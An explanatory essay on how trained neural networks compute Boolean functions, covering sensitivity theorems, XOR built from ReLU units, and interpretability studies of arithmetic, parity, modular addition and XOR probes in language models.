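Most of the evidence so far concerns the function a network computes from input to output. A circuit is the part of the network that does the computing, and it consists of gates that each combine several values into one. In a trained network these values are often features, which are yes-or-no properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as whether a sentence contains "not". Many different circuits compute the same function, so a bias toward insensitive functions does not necessarily extend to the gates.

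### One function, many circuits

XOR can be built from gates that are all less sensitive than XOR itself:

$$a \text{ XOR } b=(a\text{ OR }b)\ \text{AND NOT}\ (a\text{ AND }b)$$

XOR has average sensitivity 2, but it can be built from gates that each have average sensitivity 1. An OR and an AND each take the two inputs, and a final AND combines the OR's output with the negation of the first AND's output. A tree of 39 such XORs computes the parity of 40 bits with 117 two-input gates and 39 NOTs. The whole circuit has average sensitivity 40, the highest possible for 40 inputs, although no gate has an average sensitivity above 1 as a function of its own inputs.

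A function with low average sensitivity can also require a very sensitive part. For example, a 40-bit function might give the parity of the first 30 bits when the last ten are all 1, and 0 otherwise. Only one in 1,024 inputs has all of the last ten bits set to 1, so the function's average sensitivity is about 0.04, far below FIRST's. Yet any circuit for it must be able to compute a 30-bit parity. A two-bit XOR is even easier to overlook, because on its own in a 40-bit input it has a normalised sensitivity of 0.05, less than half that of majority.

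The sensitivity of a whole network therefore doesn't determine the sensitivity of its gates. Hahn and Rofin's sharpness theorem also applies to the first few layers of a transformer, because those layers are themselves a transformer. A feature they compute is fragile if it is highly sensitive to the input bits. But training responds to the fragility of the final answer, and a fragile feature hardly affects that answer if the network seldom uses it. So the claim that training favors insensitive gates is an inference that no existing theorem establishes.

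### XOR from a single ReLU unit

For inputs of 0 and 1, one ReLU unit computes AND, and a weighted sum then gives XOR.

| a | b | AND = ReLU(a + b − 1) | XOR = a + b − 2·AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No single ReLU unit can compute the XOR of two bits a and b. Raising one input either always pushes a unit's output up or always pushes it down, whereas raising b turns XOR on when a is 0 and off when a is 1. But XOR, like all 16 functions of two bits, is a weighted sum of a, b, their AND and a constant, so a network that already has a, b and their AND needs no further unit to compute any of these functions. For example, OR is a + b − AND.

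Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, prove the general version. If s is the number of ones among r inputs, their XOR is

$$s-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)-\dots\pm2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-r+1).$$

This takes r − 1 units if the inputs can also bypass the layer, as they can in a transformer, and r units if they can't.

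Researchers often look for features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal values that they fit to predict some property. A probe can read the XOR of two features even if the network has no XOR gate. The network may have computed only their AND, for an unrelated purpose, and the probe can then get XOR by adding the two features and subtracting twice their AND.

The network may not even have a deliberate AND. In the discussion of the post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one participant suggests that the network computes feature a slightly differently when feature b is present. If the same attention heads carry both features, for example, they have less attention to spare for a when b is there too. The internal vector then has the form

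$$a\,u+b\,v+ab\,\delta,$$

where u and v are the directions for the two features and δ is a small systematic shift that occurs only when both are present. Unless δ happens to lie in the plane of u and v, a probe can recover ab from it and so can also recover XOR. The signal would be weak compared with those for a and b, which is one way to recognise an accidental XOR.

The accuracy of a probe for XOR should also be compared with a baseline of about 75%. As another participant in that discussion points out, a probe can reach that accuracy even if the model doesn't represent XOR, because OR agrees with XOR on three of the four input combinations and the probe can compute OR from a and b alone.

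For three features the weighted sum is

$$a+b+c-2(ab+ac+bc)+4abc.$$

Pairwise interactions don't supply the last term. Without it, the sum still gives the right answer on seven of the eight combinations, so the baseline accuracy for a three-way XOR is 87.5% if all pairwise ANDs are available. For XORs of more than three features, the number of combinations becomes an obstacle. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs but about 10³⁰ possible XORs of all sizes. LLaMA-2-13B, the language model probed in the post, has internal vectors of 5,120 numbers, so it can't store all of these XORs along separate directions.

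### How AND/OR circuits limit sensitivity

Some theorems limit a function's sensitivity based on the gates in a circuit that computes it. For example, O'Donnell proves that an OR of ANDs has average sensitivity at most 2w if each AND uses at most w bits or their negations.

A short counting argument shows that the average sensitivity is at most 2w. Every single-bit flip that changes the output connects a string with output 1 to a string with output 0, so we can count these flips from the strings with output 1 and double the result. Each such string satisfies at least one AND. Flipping a bit outside that AND leaves it satisfied, so only flips of its bits, of which there are at most w, can change the output to 0. A longer argument lowers the bound to w, which the parity of w bits attains. The bound doesn't depend on the number of ANDs, so even with thousands of three-bit ANDs, the average sensitivity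 is at most 3.

If the ANDs can have any width, their number m sets the limit instead. Rossman (2017) proves that

$$s(f)\le 2p\log_2\frac{m}{p},$$

where p is the share of strings on which the output is 1. For a balanced function this is 1 + log₂m, or about 11 for a thousand ANDs. For parity on 40 bits, the inequality gives at least 2³⁹ ANDs, exactly the number it needs.

With more layers, a circuit of a given size can compute more sensitive functions. A circuit of $M$ AND and OR gates in $d$ alternating layers has average sensitivity at most of order $(\log M)^{d-1}$. Parity on $n$ bits has average sensitivity $n$, so at a fixed depth $M$ must grow exponentially with $n^{1/(d-1)}$, which shrinks quickly as layers are added. With two layers, 64-bit parity needs $2^{63}$ AND gates, or about $9 \times 10^{18}$.

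A three-layer circuit can compute the parity of 64 bits with far fewer gates by splitting them into eight blocks of eight. Each block's parity and its negation can both be written as an AND of 128 ORs, and the parity of the eight block parities is an OR of 128 ANDs. The two adjacent layers of ANDs merge into one, which leaves 2,048 ORs, 128 ANDs and the output gate. If the depth can grow with the input, a tree of XORs needs only a few gates per bit.

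These theorems don't limit neural networks in the same way, because a network's units behave more like threshold gates, which fire when a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold. AND/OR circuits of fixed depth need exponentially many gates to compute majority, because its average sensitivity is of order √n, but a single threshold gate can compute it. The network with forty hidden units that computes 40-bit parity is a two-layer circuit of threshold gates, so the trouble with parity isn't that networks can't represent it.

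An experiment by Ghoukasian and Kratsios also shows that gradient training can miss a good solution that the architecture can express. They chose a random function of eight of the bits in a 15-bit string and supplied 1,000 of the 32,768 rows of its truth table. A ReLU network trained with Adam reached 72.7% accuracy. A network with the same depth and hidden widths reached 99.3% when they inferred a logic circuit from the examples and translated it into weights. Their method had the advantage of a limit of eight bits per step, which matched the target, and the trained network did better in several of their other tests.

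A single threshold gate can't be very sensitive, though a circuit of them can. Raising a given input can only push the gate's output in one direction, so each input's influence equals the size of its correlation with the output. The squares of these n correlations add up to at most 1, so their sizes add up to at most √n. This sum is the gate's average sensitivity, which is at most 6.3 for a gate with 40 inputs.

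Threshold gates also provide the signal for gradient training that parity lacks. O'Donnell proves that at least half of a threshold gate's Fourier weight is on the constant term and the single bits. The n + 1 coefficients on these terms uniquely determine an n-input threshold gate among all Boolean functions.

### What low sensitivity implies about a circuit

The reverse direction is harder, and the theorems there are much weaker. Friedgut's junta theorem states that a function with average sensitivity s agrees, on all but a share ε of the strings, with a function of at most

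$$2^{O(s/\varepsilon)}$$

bits, however long the string is. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite the theorem to connect low sensitivity with sparse functions. For networks of ordinary size, however, it gives almost no information. With s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the explicit bound in O'Donnell's proof is about 3.5 × 10¹¹ bits.

Part of this weakness is unavoidable. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) notes that Friedgut gave examples requiring exponentially many bits. Threshold functions need far fewer, roughly the square of the average sensitivity when ε is fixed. That number can't be much smaller, because majority has an average sensitivity of about √n and no function of a small share of its bits approximates it closely.

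A function can have low average sensitivity and still depend equally on all its input bits. One example is Tribes, which divides 40 bits into ten groups of four and outputs 1 if at least one group is all ones. It outputs 1 on 48% of strings, and its average sensitivity is 2.8, compared with 4 for four-bit parity. Low sensitivity is therefore compatible with a circuit that reads the whole input. Tribes is also simple in another sense, because when the output is 1, at most four of the bits would change it if flipped individually.

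*Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation* (2026) generalises this kind of simplicity. Its main theorem concerns increasing functions, in which changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, when ones are rare among the inputs. If such a function has low total influence, adjusted for the rarity of ones, an OR of narrow ANDs approximates it. Assuming that ones are rare is realistic for language models, since most features are absent from most texts. But the permitted width of the ANDs grows exponentially with the square of the influence. The theorem also proves only that such a formula exists, so a network that computes the function may use a quite different circuit.

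### Which gates to expect

The predictions that follow are inferences. They combine what is known about whole functions with the assumption that similar pressures act on the parts.

Gates should depend on few features at a time, because attention can select a few positions and training finds a gate more easily when it has few relevant inputs. A gate could still have many inputs in total, as tribes and majority do, so the better measure is how many features could individually change its output on a typical input. One could measure this by switching each incoming feature on or off while holding the others fixed. It would count against the prediction if, on most ordinary inputs, dozens of features could each reverse a gate's output. An OR over hundreds of features wouldn't count against it, because once two of them are present, no single change can turn the OR off.

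AND, OR and other threshold gates should be more common than XOR-like gates wherever the training data permit either. Sometimes the data require XOR. For example, whether a sentence is true depends on the XOR of two features, the truth of the sentence without "not" and the presence of "not". But when the training examples seldom include both features together, the only case where XOR and OR differ, a network should treat that case as OR would, as networks did when researchers left out part of the truth table.

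Counting the gates of each type isn't enough to test this, because AND and OR would dominate even if networks chose gates at random. These are the numbers of functions that depend on all their inputs:

| Inputs | All functions | Threshold gates | Share | Parity or its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 218 | 72 | 33% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 64,594 | 1,536 | 2.4% | 0.003% |

Among two-input gates, finding four times as many ANDs and ORs as XORs would not be evidence of a preference. Gates with three or four inputs are a much better test. The prediction would fail if only about a third of three-input gates were threshold gates in tasks that didn't force the choice. A surplus of threshold gates would support the prediction, but it wouldn't show that low sensitivity was the cause, because ReLU units are naturally suited to threshold functions and gradients also favour them.

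### Wide XORs and their substitutes

An XOR of many features should be rare, appear late in training, or be computed in stages. It would appear late because parity gives only a faint gradient signal. Computing an XOR of 32 features in a single layer takes 31 ReLU units, each with all 32 features as inputs. Computing it in stages, with a tree of two-way XORs, also takes 31 units, but spreads them over five layers and combines only two values at each step. A preference for gates with few inputs would therefore favour the tree, but a preference for small circuits wouldn't, since both methods use the same number of units.

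The staged version can be detected by flipping single values at successive stages of the tree, where the number of values that can reverse the answer falls from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The prediction would be wrong if a network trained on balanced data, without intermediate answers, computed an exact XOR of many features in a single layer and learned it as early as an AND of the same features. A two-way XOR inside a large model wouldn't contradict the prediction.

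Networks should also learn approximate rules instead of exact parity-like ones when the approximation is nearly always right, because learning the exact rule would then reduce the training loss little. Suppose two features independently appear in 5% of texts each. Both appear in only 0.25% of texts, so OR agrees with XOR on 99.75%. With ten such features, OR still agrees with parity on 92.4% of texts.

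This works only because the features are rare. When all strings are equally likely, a wide parity has no good insensitive approximation. If a function with average sensitivity s has coefficient c on the full set of n bits, that coefficient alone contributes nc² to s. The function can therefore agree with parity on a share of at most

$$\frac12\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{s}{n}}\right)$$

of the strings. For 40 bits this is 68% at s = 5 and 58% at s = 1. On balanced data we should therefore expect a network either to learn the parity or to stay near guessing, while on text we should expect shortcuts that fail on rare combinations. The way to look for a shortcut is to construct inputs in which several of the rare features occur together. Correct answers on such inputs, when the training data contained hardly any of them, would be evidence against the prediction.

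Finally, a network that learns a sensitive rule should first recode its input so that the remaining step is insensitive. Parity, for instance, reduces to copying one value once the running parities are available. This moves the sensitivity into the earlier layers, which have to produce the new code. The bias predicts that they do so through steps that are each insensitive to the values they receive.

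The useful tests of this prediction concern the middle layers. The last layer alone could almost never refute it, because every network that computes the answer ends with a simple readout. In the middle layers, changing one feature should have a predictable effect on the answer, and the number of features that can reverse the answer should shrink over several layers. If that number stayed as high as it was for the raw input until a single layer produced the answer, the network would have computed the sensitive rule directly, contrary to the prediction.

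## Logic circuits found in trained networks

To find a circuit, researchers change values inside a trained network and see how its output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on one input, replace one component's value with the value it had on another input, and measure how much the output changes. If the output stays the same, they usually leave the component out of the circuit. They also use linear probes, which can show that a layer contains some information but not that later layers use it.

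Most of the circuits described below combine only a few features at each step, as the low-sensitivity bias predicts. But some transformers learn early in training to compute the parity of a hundred inputs within a few layers. The evidence on how often each type of gate occurs is much weaker, because the counts depend on the method.

### Arithmetic from many weak rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They examined Llama3-8B most closely and got similar results for Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the feedforward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer there. When the researchers fixed all components outside this circuit at their average values, the circuit achieved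 96% of the full model's performance.

Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these feedforward layers were needed. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each neuron was active and compared the result with patterns a person would recognise. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when one of the numbers is even or falls in a certain range. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and 158 gets the highest score because many neurons raise it. Of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation, 91% matched a pattern, meaning that their activity overlapped with it by more than 60%.

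These neurons fit the prediction that gates depend on few features. A range rule for one number depends only on that number, and the rule for results between 150 and 180 is an AND of two threshold gates on the difference. The final step, which adds up the support, is also insensitive to most single changes. When the researchers switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy on the prompts that the type applied to fell by 29 points on average, from 95% to about 66%.

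Addition involves an XOR, since a sum is odd exactly when one of the two numbers is odd and the other is even. A neuron that is active when both numbers are odd, the kind of pattern Nikankin and colleagues expected to find, would be an AND gate. Together with a neuron for two even numbers, it would separate even sums from odd ones without any one neuron computing XOR. Whether each number is odd is easy to obtain here because every number up to 1,000 is one token, so the model can store its oddness like any other property of a word. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process digits separately may work differently.

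The evidence on approximate rules is less direct. On the arithmetic prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong, more rules applied on average than on those it got right, but they gave the correct answer less support in total. A collection of imperfect rules would fail this way. However, the prediction was that errors should occur on combinations of features that were rare in training, and comparing total support can't test this.

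In Pythia-6.9B, the rules accumulated gradually from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. Step 23,000 was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic. Switching off the relevant neurons ruined the answers at every checkpoint, so the model probably didn't start with another method and replace it later. Gradual growth would be expected if each rule helps a little on its own.

### Counting AND and OR gates

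In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the connections inside GPT-2 small, an early language model, into AND, OR and ADDER gates. An ADDER gate sums independent contributions. The model's tasks were to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", to complete a year so that it is later than one already mentioned, and to choose between pronouns such as "themselves" and "herself".

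Their method patches in two directions. Noising starts from the normal text and replaces one internal value with its value from an altered text, such as one with a different name. Denoising starts from the altered text and restores one normal value. Suppose a gate has two inputs, and both are 1 for the normal text and 0 for the altered one:

| Gate | Output, both inputs normal | One altered | Both altered | Noising one input changes the output | Denoising one input changes the output | Label |
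|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No | AND |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes | OR |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | ADDER |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | ADDER |

The first three rows follow Chen and colleagues' definitions, which have no category for XOR. The last row shows that their procedure would label an XOR as an ADDER. One could tell the two apart by altering both inputs, because the second change adds to the first in an ADDER and cancels it in an XOR. On the Mary and John task, Chen and colleagues compared removing one connection with removing two. For the ADDER connections, removing two had a significantly larger effect, so most of these are probably not XORs, though a minority could be.

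For the same model and tasks, the proportions of the three gates depended on the method used to find the circuit. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and keeps those whose effect exceeds a threshold, gave nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP, which estimates effects from gradients, gave far fewer OR connections. EdgePruning, which trains a mask to decide which connections to keep, gave mostly ADDER connections.

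Even the equal numbers of ANDs and ORs may be an artefact. Chen and colleagues label a connection AND if it appears only in the noising circuit and OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and they made the two circuits about the same size. Two sets of equal size have equally many members outside their overlap, so this choice pushes the two counts toward each other. The labels also depend on which text counts as normal. Swapping the normal and altered texts would turn every AND gate in the table into an OR gate and every OR gate into an AND gate.

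On the Mary and John task, AND gates mostly combined attention heads with different roles. For example, an induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, needed both a head that detects repeated words and one that attends to the previous word. OR gates nearly always combined heads with the same role, so the heads served as backups for one another. Such backups make a network less sensitive to any single internal change, which is consistent with the bias toward low-sensitivity functions. Most work on circuits has relied on noising, which tends to miss these backups, so published circuits probably contain too few OR gates.

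### Parity over a hundred inputs

None of these language tasks requires computing parity. Researchers have trained transformers to simulate finite automata to see how they handle functions that depend on every input. Running parity is the simplest interesting case. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proved that a transformer can replace an automaton's steps with far fewer layers, and found that transformers learn such shortcuts through gradient-based training. For example, combining 100 symbols repeatedly in pairs takes seven rounds instead of 100 steps.

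In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for these shortcuts in trained models. Each model received a sequence of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and had to output the order of the objects after each one. A rearrangement is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps, and the parity of a sequence is whether it contains an odd or even number of odd rearrangements. The main model was Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text, which was then trained further on most of a set of one million sequences.

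Some of the trained models combined the rearrangements in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. The clearest evidence came from patching. In the early layers, deleting the value at any single position made the answer wrong, while in later layers the positions that mattered lay further and further apart. In an ideal version, the number of values that can each change the final order would fall from 100 to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. This matches the gradual decline predicted for the middle layers of a network that computes a sensitive function. Each step has only two inputs but is fully sensitive to them, since replacing either rearrangement always changes the result.

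Other models first computed the parity of the whole sequence, in parallel, in the early layers, and then used the pairwise procedure only for the remaining information about the order. For three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct order a probability of one third. Parity alone would give the same probability, because three of the six possible orders have each parity.

Some attention heads in these models attended almost exclusively to odd rearrangements. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd rearrangements than to even ones.

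| Task | Highest two scores, models that compute parity first | Highest score, other models |
|---|---|---|
| Three objects | 90% and 86% | 3% |
| Five objects | 84% and 81% | 6% |

Such heads could count the odd rearrangements, much as the first layer does in Chiang and Cholak's hand-built solution for parity. Li and colleagues don't identify the steps that turn this count into a parity.

These models learned the parity over the full length of 100 before they could predict the order of the objects, and they didn't build it up pair by pair. This counts against the prediction that wide XORs should appear late or in stages. But the training made parity much easier to learn than in the experiments where transformers failed at 40 bits. The models had to give the order after every rearrangement, so each sequence came with 100 answers, and the first few required only short parities. The prediction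 was about training without intermediate answers, so these results limit its scope but don't refute it.

Models that first computed parity generalised less well to longer sequences. Their parity predictions stayed accurate at greater lengths than their predictions of the exact order. A correct order always has the correct parity, so parity accuracy could not have failed first. But the gap between the two suggests that the weak point was the procedure for computing the remaining information, even though proofs show that parity solutions are fragile.

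Which of the two mechanisms a model learned depended partly on chance, since the order of the training data could decide it. GPT-2 models split about evenly. Pythia models usually combined rearrangements in pairs if they had been pretrained on text, and usually computed parity first if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference. Models that Li and colleagues trained on parity alone before the main task used the parity mechanism, even if they were pretrained Pythia models. So architectural bias alone can't determine which circuit a transformer learns.

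### Numbers recoded as waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, where the count starts again from 0 after 112. Addition modulo 2 is XOR, and for any modulus, changing either number alone always changes the answer. The network had 512 hidden units and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these quickly but began to answer the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

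The network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle $w_ka$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the attention and feedforward layers do through identities such as

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$

The score of each possible answer c is close to

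$$\sum_k\alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are fixed weights. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer.

The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would hardly be enough, because two wrong answers would score 99.8% as high as the right one. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

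The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with the formula's values reduced the error on new pairs. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, accuracy fell to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved performance. This is much stronger evidence than a probe result because it shows that the network depends on the waves.

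Modulo 2, the only useful frequency maps the bits 0 and 1 to the angles 0 and π. Their sines are zero and their cosines are +1 and −1, so the identity reduces to the rule that the sign of the XOR of two bits is the product of their signs. The network's method therefore generalizes the ±1 notation that turns parities into products.

The recoding agrees with the prediction that a network should first re-encode its input so that the remaining step is simple. Once the network has the sines and cosines, it only needs products of two of them. But the task has only two inputs, so it can't test whether the network would avoid gates with many inputs. The low-sensitivity bias may also not be the cause of the recoding. Nanda and colleagues found that the network didn't generalise without regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. That penalty could favour a compact set of waves by itself.

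They also found that the wave circuit grew gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped only later, when the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. This complicates any test of whether a circuit appears late, because a researcher who dated the circuit by the jump would have placed it too late.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a similar recoding for multiplication modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, or 5, which matches 12 modulo 7. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into addition, which a network can carry out with waves.

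Earlier analyses of multiplication used the ordinary Fourier transform, which suits addition. They found that the networks used all frequencies and concluded that the algorithm was different and harder to interpret. In the transform that suits multiplication, the number code is sparse and the neurons fall into clean groups by frequency. The number of features a network seems to combine therefore depends on the transform used to describe it, and a gate may look wide only because nobody has yet tried the right features.

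Networks trained on the same task can also learn different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings on addition modulo n, in which one-layer feedforward networks used about n/2 frequencies and one-layer transformers used far fewer. For addition modulo 113, a feedforward network would use about 56, compared with the five that Nanda and colleagues found in a transformer. Different training settings also produced different circuits, so a circuit found in one network is weak evidence of what networks generally learn.

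### XORs that a probe can read

The post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* tests a claim by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that if a probe can read two features from a model, it can usually also read their XOR, even when the model has no obvious use for it. Marks, who wrote the post, found this implausible but concluded from tests on LLaMA-2-13B that Shah was right. If the model had learned a gate for each of these XORs, XOR gates could be as common as ANDs and ORs, contrary to the prediction.

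Other tests gave weaker results. One participant in the discussion put the name Alice or Bob in front of Amazon reviews and probed a different model for the XOR of the name and the reviewer's verdict. The probes were more than 90% accurate on each feature but at most 75% accurate on the XOR, and OR alone can reach 75%. The participant called these results preliminary. Another participant reported XOR accuracy above 75% in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

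An XOR can also be readable in a network with random weights, because an untrained ReLU unit that receives both features usually supplies the interaction between them that a probe needs. A fair test therefore has to compare the trained model with a random one. Marks did this by shuffling the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, and some probes on the shuffled model scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

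The likely reason was the small amount of data. Marks fit the probe on 2,400 of the 3,000 statements, in a space of 5,120 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, a probe can fit almost any set of labels, including accidental patterns. For example, if half of all the statements about India are true, but by chance most of those in the training set are true, then most of those in the test set must be false. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth will be wrong on most of them. Marks accepted this explanation and repeated the experiment with 10,000 new inputs.

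The participants disagreed about whether the model uses its XORs. Shah suspected that some are useful, such as the XOR of a statement's content with the presence of "not", and that the rest are accidental. He expected the useful ones to be much stronger in the model's internal values than the accidental ones. Marks replied that the XORs in his experiments seemed useless for predicting text. If they weren't accidental, the model must have learned to compute many XORs regardless of which it would need. Another participant found this plausible, because early layers have no information about what later layers will need. On that view, useless XORs should disappear from models trained to very low error, and deleting them should make a model worse at learning from examples in its prompt.

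Deleting or reversing an XOR inside the model would be a better test than any probe. If this changed the output as expected, the model would be using the XOR. Without such a test, the probe results are only weak evidence against the prediction, because faint XORs can arise as a by-product of other computations.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

A network may contain more than one circuit that reproduces its behaviour perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained feedforward networks small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, they found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed.

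They then tried to read each of these circuits as a set of logic gates. In a valid reading, applying each neuron's gate to its inputs had to give the same result as translating the neuron's activity into 0 or 1. The circuits had an average of 536 valid readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from a formula and looking for neurons that matched its intermediate values, even when they altered those values in both the formula and the network. The two formulas they tested for XOR both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways, so this search didn't identify a single explanation either.

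The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of readings, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are much larger but also perform many tasks, so these results don't show how ambiguous their circuits are. In a network somewhat larger than the gate networks, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers.

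This ambiguity affects counts of gate types. The ratio of ANDs to ORs has little meaning, because NOT (a AND b) is the same function as (NOT a) OR (NOT b). This does not affect the prediction, which groups AND and OR together as threshold gates. The share of XORs is a more serious problem, because it depends on how finely one divides the network. Méloux and colleagues' network, taken as a whole, is one XOR gate, which gives an XOR share of 100%, but a formula for the same network can consist entirely of ANDs, ORs and negations, which gives a share of zero.

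A single ReLU unit cannot compute the XOR of two bits it receives directly, whichever gate researchers label it as. Researchers also don't need to decide which gate a unit is to measure how many of its incoming features can reverse its output. They still have to choose the features, and that choice can change the result considerably, as past research on modular multiplication shows.

### Which circuits researchers find

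The tasks that researchers choose also affect which gates they find. Modular addition and rearrangements have exact answers that depend on every input, so a network that solves them must compute something parity-like. Finding parity-like circuits in these networks shows that training can produce them, but it is little evidence of how often training does so on ordinary text. The language tasks, which involve names, years and pronouns, can mostly be solved without an XOR of many inputs, so they are a poor test of whether training can produce one.

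Researchers also tend to study what a model does well. Nikankin and colleagues, for instance, located their circuit using only prompts that the model completed correctly. This makes it easier to see how the model reaches right answers, but it could hide the approximate rules that the bias predicts, because an approximate rule differs from the exact one only on the inputs where it fails.

Patching should detect sensitive gates more easily than insensitive ones. Flipping any one input of a wide XOR flips its output, so a researcher who changes one value at a time would notice all of its inputs, whereas changing one input of a wide OR often has no effect. If language models relied on many wide XORs, patching would therefore have had a good chance of finding them, so their absence from the arithmetic circuits is slight evidence for the prediction. Methods that average positive and negative effects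 over many texts are less likely to find XORs, because flipping one input raises the output about as often as it lowers it, and the average can be close to zero.

Researchers can also miss XORs because of the categories they use. Chen and colleagues' scheme has no category for them. Nikankin and colleagues warn that they defined their rules by what people can recognise, so some of the 9% of neurons they couldn't classify may combine features in ways nobody thought to look for.

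Researchers would get a more reliable count by picking neurons at random instead of starting from a task, and by fixing the list of features in advance. They would then switch the incoming features on and off, singly and together, to obtain each neuron's truth table. Repeating the count on a network with shuffled weights would show how much of any surplus of threshold gates comes from training.
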